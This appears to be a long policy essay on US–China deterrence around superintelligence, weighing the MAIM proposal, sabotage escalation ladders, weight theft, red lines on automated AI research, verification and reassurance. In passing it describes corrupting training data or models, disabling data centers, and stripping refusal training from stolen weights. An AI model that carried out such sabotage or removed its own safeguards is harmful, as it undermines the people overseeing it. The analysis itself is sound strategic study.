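How much a delay is worth depends on what the attacker does with it. Just to catch up, China would have to delay the United States by the full length of the American lead while keeping its own work going at full speed. The calculation above suggests that destroying the five largest American sites would gain China less than two months. To gain more, it would need to hit many more sites and stop the supply of new chips. It could hardly do that without a general war, in which its own data centers would also be targets.

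A short delay might matter more if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, argued that a project using thousands of AI agents to automate research would probably take months and that a rival could notice and disrupt it. Losing six weeks at that stage could mean losing several generations of models. But the developer would still have its research methods and the latest saved copy of its model, and could start again wherever it had enough chips. The attacker would need to catch up, negotiate a halt or attack again before the developer recovered.

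Denial would mean keeping a country from building or running advanced AI for years. An attacker would have to control the country's supply of chips, watch its data centers and account for every copy of its models. Accounting for every copy may be impossible, since anyone can already download open-weight models that are only months behind the best. Iraq's nuclear program ended after the country lost a war in 1991 and had to admit inspectors, who found and destroyed what the bombing had missed. No state could impose such inspections on the United States or China without first defeating a nuclear power.

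## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The threat of sabotage might deter a government from starting an AI project even if the sabotage would only delay it. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that the United States and China can already wreck each other's AI projects, and that both should stay able to do so to deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence.

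### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that built superintelligence would threaten all the others, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and get everyone killed. Other states therefore have a reason to stop such a project before it finishes. They also have the means, because a frontier project needs enormous data centers and runs on networks that foreign spies can enter. A government that expects its rivals to disable its project should see little point in racing.

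According to Wildeford and Delaney, threatening sabotage works as a deterrent only if China expects an American superintelligence to dominate it and would rather risk war than accept that. The United States must then prefer slowing down to a war with China. If China doubts the danger, or the United States doubts that China would act, the race continues.

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack" and arrange the options on an escalation ladder. The attacker first spies on the project to learn how it works. Hackers or recruited insiders can then tamper with the training data or the model to make the model perform worse. If that fails, the attacker can openly disrupt the data center's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data center, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. On the top rung, the attacker threatens targets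 unrelated to AI.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the ladder gives the target several chances to back down. It also suits an attacker that doesn't know whether the milder steps will work. Most rungs are deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail. Only the top rung is clearly deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds.

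Hendrycks and colleagues expect this balance to need active maintenance. They want an understanding modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's weapons. Neither side would put its largest data centers out of the other's reach, for instance by burying them. They also suggest building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and developing better cyberattacks, so that nobody needs to use missiles.

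Governments would also tell each other which projects they considered intolerable, and distinguish those from data centers that only serve customers. The threat of sabotage would give them leverage to demand inspections. MAIM is part of a wider strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with China.

### Stolen weights under MAIM

A defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney called the theft of model weights arguably a kind of maiming attack, even though the owner still has a working model afterwards. The danger to the balance of power comes from the gap between two states' AI capabilities. Sabotage narrows that gap by holding the leader back, while theft closes it, at least for a while, by letting the trailing state catch up.

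MAIM is also supposed to reduce the danger that a state will lose control of a superintelligence, and theft does not help with that. Sabotaging a rival's project gains time, but stealing the model leaves two states with a dangerous model, each worried about what the other will do with it. The former leader may also go faster, because it has lost the lead that would have let it slow down.

Hendrycks and colleagues call it implausible that companies could secure their weights against a superpower, and warn that trying would raise the risk of escalation. They still want companies to keep weights away from terrorists. These positions are consistent because threats can deter a government with cities and data centers of its own but may not deter a terrorist group, so the only safe option is to prevent terrorists from getting the weights. This suggests protection of roughly SL3 or SL4 on RAND's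 scale, which should stop criminals but not a top-priority operation by China.

Poor security also helps MAIM work. Spies who get into a rival's project can tell their government what the rival is building, and hackers who get in can damage it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge another reason to leave states a way in. They think countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war once they saw no way left to sabotage a rival's project or steal its models. This is close to the hypothesis that theft is a safer way for a trailing state to catch up.

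Security that stops terrorists but not China becomes harder to maintain as weaker groups get better at hacking. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Hacktron reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change to it as proof. It didn't take any weights, which may be much better protected. But if a startup can get that far, the difference between the security needed to stop terrorists and the security needed to stop China may be very small.

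If a state steals an American model, terrorists could steal that state's copy, and American security could not stop them. A policy that tolerates theft by China therefore relies on Chinese security to keep the weights from everyone else, although outsiders know very little about how good that security is.

The opposite problem arises if companies keep states out. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about strong security. It also shows that their arrangement is fragile, because companies have good commercial reasons to improve their defences and no reason to stop while foreign states can still sabotage their projects.

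Harjas draws the opposite conclusion from the same weak security. He thinks the United States shouldn't let its companies develop more advanced AI until they can keep out state hackers. If China stole an AI that could do research better than people, the United States would lose the lead it might have used to slow down and make the technology safe. That argument works only if the leader would use its lead for safety. MAIM doesn't depend on the leader's good intentions, but it does need a rival that notices the danger in time and acts sensibly.

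A developer may be able to protect its weights from everyone and still leave its project open to sabotage, because the defences against theft and sabotage overlap only partly. A strict limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from copying several terabytes of weights, but it wouldn't prevent a missile strike or stop an insider from corrupting a training run. Terrorists would therefore be unable to get the weights, and the threat of sabotage behind MAIM would remain. The drawback is that the trailing state could no longer close the gap by theft, its mildest option, and its next option would do damage.

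### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back with devastating effect. Each side keeps control of its weapons, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of these features: an obvious trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They consider the other three uncertain.

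Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear comparison is a teaching aid. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while a state using MAIM would act before its rival finished the dangerous project. Unlike a nuclear power, it therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That precedent isn't very encouraging, because the United States bombed Iran again eight months after the June 2025 strikes, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

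The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a critique of MAIM soon after the proposal appeared. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the critique and says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance. He argues that peace held because neither side could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the first strike the means of keeping the peace.

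*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show a feature of the nuclear balance that an AI race lacks. Suppose a first strike costs *I* and disarms the enemy with probability π. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With invented values of 10 for *I*, 0.5 for π and 1,000 for *D*, an attack makes sense only if the prize is worth at least 1,020. Doubling the damage from retaliation raises that threshold to 2,020, so both sides are safer when nuclear war looks worse.

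In the model's AGI race, the threshold for going ahead doesn't depend on *D*. A state that waits is in just as much danger, because its rival may build the system and cause the disaster anyway, so fear of a catastrophe doesn't hold states back. MAIM is meant to give them a reason for restraint, since a state gains less by starting a project that its rival will probably wreck. How much less depends on whether the rival can see the project, is willing to attack it and can do enough damage.

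### Where to draw the red line

A state that makes a deterrent threat normally specifies which act will trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone can do this for AI, because progress comes in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. They call this "salami slicing". China might tolerate each new American model because it is only slightly better than the last, and so end up tolerating a superintelligence.

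Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line around "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs entirely without people. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI on their own. This is a sensible place to look for a line because intelligence recursion is the most likely way for a lead of months to become decisive, and also a likely way for a developer to lose control.

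They add that a deterrent doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But both governments would know within minutes if a cyberattack had blacked out the East Coast. If a company handed the last of its research over to AI, its rivals might not know for months, and the company itself might have trouble identifying the date it happened.

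MIRI thinks this red line comes too late. Abecassis points out that the same agents can write ordinary software or do AI research, so a company could move from acceptable to forbidden use very quickly. Some people think an intelligence recursion could then finish before a rival identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Even months would give a government little time to confirm its intelligence reports, warn its rival and try milder forms of escalation before harsher ones.

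Setting the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, doesn't solve the problem. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so a ban on one would also cover the other. Developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill, and they can improve the model considerably after its first tests.

MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Other states can see and count these more easily, but the world would have to give up or delay many harmless uses of AI. The proposal has also become harder to apply since 2025, because a limit low enough to be effective might require the United States to dismantle data centers it has already built.

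### Whether automated research has reached the line

In 2026 AI research came closer to Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, and the line became harder to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because coding agents now do crucial work in AI engineering. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a post that had drawn 170 million views (reproduced in Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). The latest estimate from the *AI 2027* forecasters implies that full automation could come in 2027.

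Hendrycks and Khoja's definition excludes AI-assisted research, in which people still do part of the work. This draws a clear line in theory, but most of the acceleration could come before anyone crosses it. That could happen if AI did part of the research almost instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed.

| Share of research work done by AI | How much faster research goes |
|---|---|
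| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The real gains would be smaller, because experiments take time and chips even if an AI designs them, but the pattern would be similar. A company whose AI did 90 percent of the work could be moving several times faster than its rivals and still truthfully say that it hadn't started a recursion, because its human staff took part every day.

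A rival watching from outside would also find it hard to tell 80 percent automation from 95 percent. It might act too late if it waited for full automation, but an attack at 80 percent would target something every leading company does. A limit on the speed of research, or on the computing power a developer may give AI research agents, would catch the danger earlier. Checking compliance with either limit would require much better information than satellites can provide.

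### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliably observing rivals' AI projects is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Rivals might miss a sudden breakthrough. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might hide its project underground or spread it over many sites. Even if the project were visible, foreign officials might not be able to judge how dangerous it was.

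The automated researchers would be easy to miss. On the assumptions used earlier for a stolen model, 5,000 agents would need 25 running copies, or 1,600 H100-equivalents, about 0.1 percent of Colossus 2. Their experiments would take far more computing power, but from orbit they would look much like any other training run.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is a problem with any race to superintelligence. They expect states to rely on spies at first, since security at most companies is "remarkably lax", and say states could later add inspections and chips that report their location. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards such measures, which few would adopt without a strong reason.

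MIRI finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can detect the crossing, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it do so. To get those inspections, it might have to threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which would look a lot like blackmail.

Inspections have their own drawbacks, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) shows from the history of arms control. Verifying a ban on underground nuclear tests required on-site inspections because seismographs couldn't always tell a test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

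Daley thinks AI makes this trade-off worse, because better analysis lets inspectors learn more secrets from the same records. He also notes that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no reason to join a system that would warn its rival. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage would have to convince that leader that the advantage is unattainable, so the inspections depend on the threat already being convincing.

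### Knowing who did the damage

Wildeford and Delaney think attribution would be much harder than with a nuclear attack, since advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers. MAIM's defender replied that they were discussing attacks carried out by AI, while MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, and that whoever fired a missile at a data center would soon be identified. But a corrupted training run, which is lower on the escalation ladder and far more likely than a missile strike, would be harder to trace.

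Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. A government that expects somebody to sabotage its project has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur is. This is right about deterrence by denial.

However, they also want sabotage to send a message. If talks fail to make a red line clear, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". The victim can't understand the message unless it knows that someone sabotaged the project, who did it and why. If it thinks a bug caused the training run to fail, it will try again. If it blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against an innocent state. An attacker will therefore rarely be able to communicate through sabotage and still plausibly deny it.

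### Whether sabotage would work well enough

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attacker could count on stopping a project that can rebuild or move its data centers. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cutting the power may not work quickly either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, report two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection but kept running on on-site backup power.

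In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, MIRI's Abecassis saw the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's projects in secret. Both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped AI development. He calls this a limited sample, but past attacks on nuclear programs also mostly caused delays.

The threat of delay may not deter a government that expects a huge gain from success. If a project costs 10 and success would be worth 1,000, the government should go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 99 percent chance of stopping it. If the rival would also do 500 worth of other damage whenever it stopped the project, a 66 percent chance would be enough to deter the government. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment, where the risk of a wider war is much greater.

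Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or suffers a maiming attack, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival insists on racing. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow the research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what sort of government they faced and could consider "sober next steps".

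They don't say what those steps would be, and by then the lower rungs of the ladder would already have failed. The reply does show that MAIM could slow a race, which may matter a lot, but it gives much less reason to think the race would stop or end peacefully.

MAIM is most likely to deter a government that already fears losing control of its own AI system. Such a government expects to gain less from building the system, so even the threat of unreliable sabotage might be enough to stop it. MAIM is least likely to deter a leader who is sure that superintelligence means permanent victory.

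### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A state that could sabotage a rival might not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader who ordered a cyberattack on an American AI project would therefore risk nuclear retaliation, and a missile strike would be riskier still. He might prefer to risk American domination.

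The United States could encourage that decision. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which Washington promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects and makes them harder to find and damage. The defender of MAIM who replied to them calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Either side could defeat MAIM by moving fast enough.

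Hendrycks and Khoja expect that once officials understand what superintelligence could do, they will come to see a bid for it as an act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think the phrase better describes the bid for dominance.

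Norms may well change this way, but governments would have to agree on who was seeking dominance. American officials would probably describe their own automated research as commercial, or as a defence against China. They would then see a Chinese attack as unprovoked aggression, even if Beijing did not.

The target also has to be able to comply. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI system at short notice. If China gave the United States a few days to stop a training run, the president might have to rely on the company's cooperation or go to court. Most companies would probably cooperate in such an emergency, but China could mistake a legal delay for defiance.

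Threats of milder sabotage are much easier to believe. Intelligence agencies already break into each other's networks, and a spoiled training run probably wouldn't start a war, but it probably wouldn't end an AI program either. The central weakness of MAIM between nuclear powers is that the attacks most likely to stop a program are the ones a sensible leader would be most afraid to order.

### When the trailing state gains from trading damage

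A trailing state might welcome an exchange of sabotage because, although both sides would progress more slowly, the gap between them would also grow more slowly. By the rough calculation used earlier for the aftermath of a theft, China's shortage of chips would put it about seven and a half months further behind the United States in a year. If each side's sabotage halved the other's speed, China would fall less than four months further behind.

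If that is what the trailing state cares about, it has a reason to attack whether or not the leader has crossed a red line. The leader then has less reason to respect the line, because restraint won't protect its projects. Deterrence breaks down, and the two states settle into a long campaign of mutual sabotage like the one in MIRI's tabletop games.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that this is much of what they want. *Against racing to AGI* lists slowing both sides down together as an advantage of deterrence. Slower progress could give both countries more time to make their systems safe. A trailing state's threats against the leader are also more believable because it is willing to accept damage in return.

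This reply depends on the campaign being stable, but each act of sabotage is another chance for someone to mistake an accident for an attack or retaliate against the wrong target. The leading state would also have strong reasons to harden its projects, hide them and respond with more damage than it suffered. A trailing state that relies on stolen models has less reason to damage their source, so MAIM is probably more stable when the trailing state can steal the leader's models than when it can't.

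### Description or recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' situation. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed on the same proposal, they expect that "it will become the default regime". Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting that states would behave this way or recommending that they do.

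The defender of MAIM who answered them agreed that the paper could have been clearer, and separated its descriptive claim from its recommendation. The descriptive claim is that states can spy on and cripple each other's large AI projects, and would have a reason to if the gap between them became large enough. The recommendation is that states preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes, by keeping computing power concentrated and not hardening their data centers.

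The descriptive claim is partly right. Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on rival AI projects, and that military hackers need little reason to prepare attacks on data centers, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. But the ability to sabotage a rival's project deters the rival only if it expects sabotage and changes its plans as a result.

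MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Some sabotage could have been secret, and a developer might have mistaken a sabotaged training run for an ordinary failure. But secrecy can't explain the lack of threats, because a deterrent threat has to reach the government it is meant to deter. American developers have also shown little sign of slowing down for fear of Chinese sabotage.

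Statements by officials and experts also fit MAIM poorly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. Trump wasn't responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, but a government that intends to win has rejected the restraint MAIM would require. It could still adopt the other half of MAIM and sabotage a Chinese project that came too close.

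Mazarr thinks neither side is reasoning in MAIM's terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't expect China to be at a profound disadvantage soon, and that they think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Smith's complaint in September that somebody needs to make China "properly scared" also suggests that China isn't yet alarmed, though he is an outside commentator with no special knowledge of Beijing's thinking.

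MAIM is therefore better understood as a recommendation based on a real vulnerability. Its advice to talk about red lines before a crisis is useful even to a government that rejects the rest. Its advice to remain open to sabotage is much harder to follow, since a government would have to leave its most valuable industry exposed and trust its rival to attack only for good reasons. Mazarr instead proposes that both countries make their AI industries harder to damage and promise not to attack each other's. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience.

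## Measures that could reduce the incentive to strike

A state has a reason to attack if it expects attacking to leave it better off than holding back. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts measures against preventive attacks on AI projects into three strategies by which part of this comparison they change.

| Strategy | What it changes | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
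| Protect | The chance that an attack works | Hardened or hidden sites, backups, spare capacity in allied countries | The state pays for it immediately, in money and speed |
| Threaten to respond | The cost of attacking | Sanctions, counterattacks | The rival may doubt the threat or expect to escape blame |
| Reassure | What the rival expects if it doesn't attack | Shared technology, transparency, deliberate vulnerability | The stronger state may break its promises later |

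Mueller warns that these strategies can undermine each other. "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure," he writes. If the United States built its most advanced AI under a mountain, Chinese missiles couldn't reach it, but China would also have no way to stop whatever the project produced. Sharing technology may reassure a rival but also make it better at attacking. Forces that can retaliate against an attack can usually also be used to launch one.

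Some measures avoid this conflict. Most ways of protecting an AI industry add little offensive power, so they should frighten a rival much less than new missiles would. Mueller thinks better tools for identifying attackers are plainly desirable, whichever strategy a state prefers.

He also includes a more aggressive kind of protection, in which a state attacks its rival's weapons before the rival can use them. Between the United States and China, such an attack could start the war it was meant to prevent.

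### Resilience and the AGI Rideout strategy

The AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND's Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, relies mainly on protection. It draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as they appear. Frelinger and Mueller's goal is for the country to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep its options open afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down.

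China gains less from bombing American data centers if other sites can take over their work, and the United States has less reason to bomb the chips running a stolen model if it can defend itself against the model. Neither effect depends on China believing an American promise, which is a big advantage because the two governments trust each other so little.

The cost is harder to judge. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the strategy, gives reasons to doubt that it would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest. According to the post, their plan includes hardening and dispersing the industry, a new agency to develop countermeasures, and an intelligence center to watch foreign AI. Companies would have to use chips and engineers for resilience while their competitors used them to build better models.

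Mueller acknowledged in 2025 that protecting only some targets may achieve little, because an attacker can choose among data centers, power lines, chip factories, software and people. Private companies may also resist giving up efficiency to guard against a danger they don't believe in.

The blog post raises two more serious objections to resilience. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a country that is merely resilient may fall too far behind to recover. Beijing might also see the hardening as preparation for a breakout. The second risk depends on what the United States hardens, since keeping spare transformers at commercial data centers looks harmless compared with moving a secret project underground. Resilience does much less to answer the first objection, apart from protecting the nuclear forces that Fearon expects to keep even a badly outmatched country safe from conquest.

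### Whether securing weights makes an attack less likely

Weight security is the most disputed form of protection because preventing theft also preserves the leading state's advantage. In the theft-or-strike model, it gave the leading state less reason to attack but gave the trailing state more.

Better security for model weights could reduce the leading country's incentive to strike. A government that trusts its companies' defences doesn't need to destroy the chips a thief would use to run their models. It also has less reason to rush a model into use before somebody copies it. And if fewer intruders reach the weights, officials will have fewer chances to mistake theft for sabotage.

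Secure weights also let a country make some promises about what its model will refuse to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training behind its refusals. If the United States told China that its best model would never help design a disarming attack, the promise would cover only the American copy. A third country or a terrorist group that had stolen the weights could remove the restriction.

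One argument against securing model weights is that the trailing state would lose its easiest way to catch up. While theft is easy, Chinese leaders can expect an American advantage to last only months. If American companies shut Chinese spies out, the same advantage might look permanent. China would also lose information, since a spy who reads a company's test results may be able to report that a new model is only a modest improvement. Without such reports, a frightened Chinese government would be more likely to misjudge what the model can do.

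The transition to stronger security could be especially dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects some critical protections, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, to take years. Chinese intelligence would probably notice this work and try to steal as much as possible before it was finished. If the theft failed, Beijing might conclude that it had no safe options left.

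On balance, the argument for securing weights is stronger, but it depends on timing. Neither government now seems to think that a lead of several months threatens its survival, and when the stakes are low, the trailing state in the model never strikes, however secure the weights are. Improving security now is therefore unlikely to provoke an attack. Waiting until AI was improving itself and then suddenly securing everything would be much riskier. The SL5 Task Force is planning for a six-month switch to SL5, which would be useful, but a company that made the switch without warning would signal to Beijing that it had something extraordinary to hide.

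Better security would probably not stop states from trying to steal model weights. Mueller notes that a high chance of failure deters an attacker only if trying is expensive, and hacking is often cheap. In the model, an attempt costs 1 and a successful theft is worth 35, so a state should keep trying unless its chance of success falls below about 3 percent.

### Securing weights and sharing the benefits

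The leading state could also secure its weights and give the trailing state some of what it would have gained by stealing them. In the model, when 50 is at stake and the weights are perfectly secure, the trailing state expects to lose 50 if it does nothing and 40 if it strikes. It would therefore do better not to strike if the leading state offered it benefits worth more than 10 and would withdraw them after an attack.

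If the leader loses whatever its rival gains, it loses a little over 10 by making this offer. It loses more than that by leaving the weights exposed if theft has a better than 29 percent chance of success. So both states can prefer secure weights with sharing to weights that are easy to steal. But if the rival thinks the leader is only 50 percent likely to keep sharing, the offer has to be worth 20. If the stake rises to 100, even an offer that the rival fully trusts has to be worth 35.

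The leader would have to choose what to share. Mueller mentions joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese companies. Open access to the best American models would be simpler, but Chinese companies could use it to distill them. Sharing finished results, such as new drugs or better crop varieties, would benefit China while revealing much less about the model that produced them.

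Voluntary disclosure could replace some of the information that spies provide. American officials might tell their Chinese counterparts in advance about a large jump in AI ability and show them some of the test results. This would help most when the truth was less alarming than the rumours. If the truth was more alarming, disclosure could frighten Beijing into acting, and Delaney warns that successful spying might do the same.

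Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. After a single gift, the receiver has nothing to lose by attacking the next day. Sharing also prevents open strikes better than it prevents covert sabotage, because a saboteur who escapes notice keeps receiving the benefits.

### Declared responses to theft and attack

The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as their top AI security priority. Under the proposal, the US government would decide in advance how to respond to a theft of weights or an attack on AI infrastructure, with options including sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified policy, and the government would warn other governments through a short, deliberately less specific public statement.

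Gekker and colleagues argue that rivals may now see theft as an acceptable risk, because private companies own the weights and the US government has never said how it would respond if someone stole them. If the government responds to a theft without a policy already in place, it may suffer the consequences of escalation without having deterred the theft. They add that no government office is responsible for producing such a policy.

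Announcing a response in advance could also reduce misunderstandings. If American officials had said they would answer weight theft with sanctions on the companies that benefited, Chinese leaders would recognise the sanctions as that response. Unexplained damage to a Chinese training run would be much harder to interpret.

Clear red lines have drawbacks, though. Mueller points out that a precise line shows the rival how far it can safely go, while a vaguer threat might keep it further away. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out explicit threats over the past decade. Failing to carry out a threat to punish theft could make a later threat to punish bombing less believable.

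A promise of automatic retaliation is poorly suited to theft because the owner may discover the theft months late or never. Gekker and colleagues think the American government usually identifies who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. A president who had made such a promise might have to act on evidence that the public could not see. Naming particular AI assets as vital could also show rivals which ones are most worth attacking.

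Punishing theft too heavily could encourage a state to strike instead. In the model, if theft has a 45 percent chance of success, the trailing state expects to lose about 35 by trying it and 40 by striking. A punishment of 10 with a 50 percent chance of being caught raises the expected loss from theft to just over 40, which makes striking slightly better. The penalty for theft must therefore be well below the penalty for an attack, so that a state that steals always has something more to lose by attacking. Gekker and colleagues propose research on graduated responses, though their main concern is proportionality.

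The United States could reasonably draw a clear line at physical attacks and at sabotage that kills people, while promising milder, less specific consequences for theft. Victims notice missiles at once and can usually tell who fired them. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces already do much to discourage large attacks, and the same is true of China's.

He mentions that a state could make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting its data centers near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. This conflicts directly with MAIM, since Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers far from cities. Their choice is better, because putting data centers near civilians reduces the chance of a strike by making it much worse if it happens.

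### Promises of restraint

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" that relies more on reassurance than AGI Rideout does. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also need good intelligence about the other's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and broad resilience against AI-related threats.

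This plan also relies mostly on resilience. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI industry, and to keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. He admits that promises alone won't settle much between governments that trust each other so little, but they would provide a starting point for cooperation on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

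Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, neither side faces a single moment when it must attack or lose everything. His argument is persuasive where progress depends on building factories or running medical trials, which take time. It is weaker for hacking and AI research, where a better model can be useful within days.

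A promise not to attack is easy to make, and a government planning to dominate its rival would make it too. *Demonstrating Restraint* shows why even a large sacrifice may not reassure the rival. As an invented example, suppose avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 50 to a peaceful American government and 150 to one that intends to dominate China later. The aggressive government would match any sacrifice the peaceful one was willing to make, so China would learn nothing from it. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word is more convincing, but in this example it would have to exceed the extra 100 that domination is worth.

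One proposal is to place American AI chips in a country the United States doesn't control, where the host could seize or destroy them as a penalty if the United States broke its promise. Americans could keep using the chips remotely. This would create a new risk of weight theft, because a copy of any model running on those chips would be stored in the host country. American companies could keep their best models at home, but they would then get less use out of the chips abroad.

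More conventional measures might help a little. Congress could require a president to consult it before any first strike and tighten the rules that sometimes let presidents delay reporting covert operations. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The Chinese government might doubt that any of these measures would restrain a determined president.

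However, reassurance can work without making China completely certain. If China's leaders see a 30 percent chance that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to threaten China's survival, they see a 15 percent risk of such a threat. Lowering the second figure to 30 percent cuts the risk to 9 percent. If they would attack only at a risk above 10 percent, even this fairly weak reassurance would prevent a war.

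American proposals can also make reassurance harder. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends AI talks with China. It also recommends that the U.S. government run an exercise on the circumstances in which it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. An article on the news site Futurism, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), presented this as a call to consider bombing.

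An exercise is far from a decision to attack, and governments plan for many things they never do. But Mueller expects foreign audiences to notice whatever confirms their existing suspicions, and that headline would readily do so. CNAS, an American think tank, wants the United States to have the option of theft if it falls behind, which is the same alternative to force that better security would deny China.

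### What an agreement would have to verify

Daley examines a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation and allow monitoring. They could still train whatever they wanted. Each government would get warning of the other's progress, which could make a surprise less likely to cause panic.

Data center operators would have to keep records of chip use that nobody could secretly alter. A joint organisation would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access to a site if they didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The governments would also need help from other countries that host large numbers of chips.

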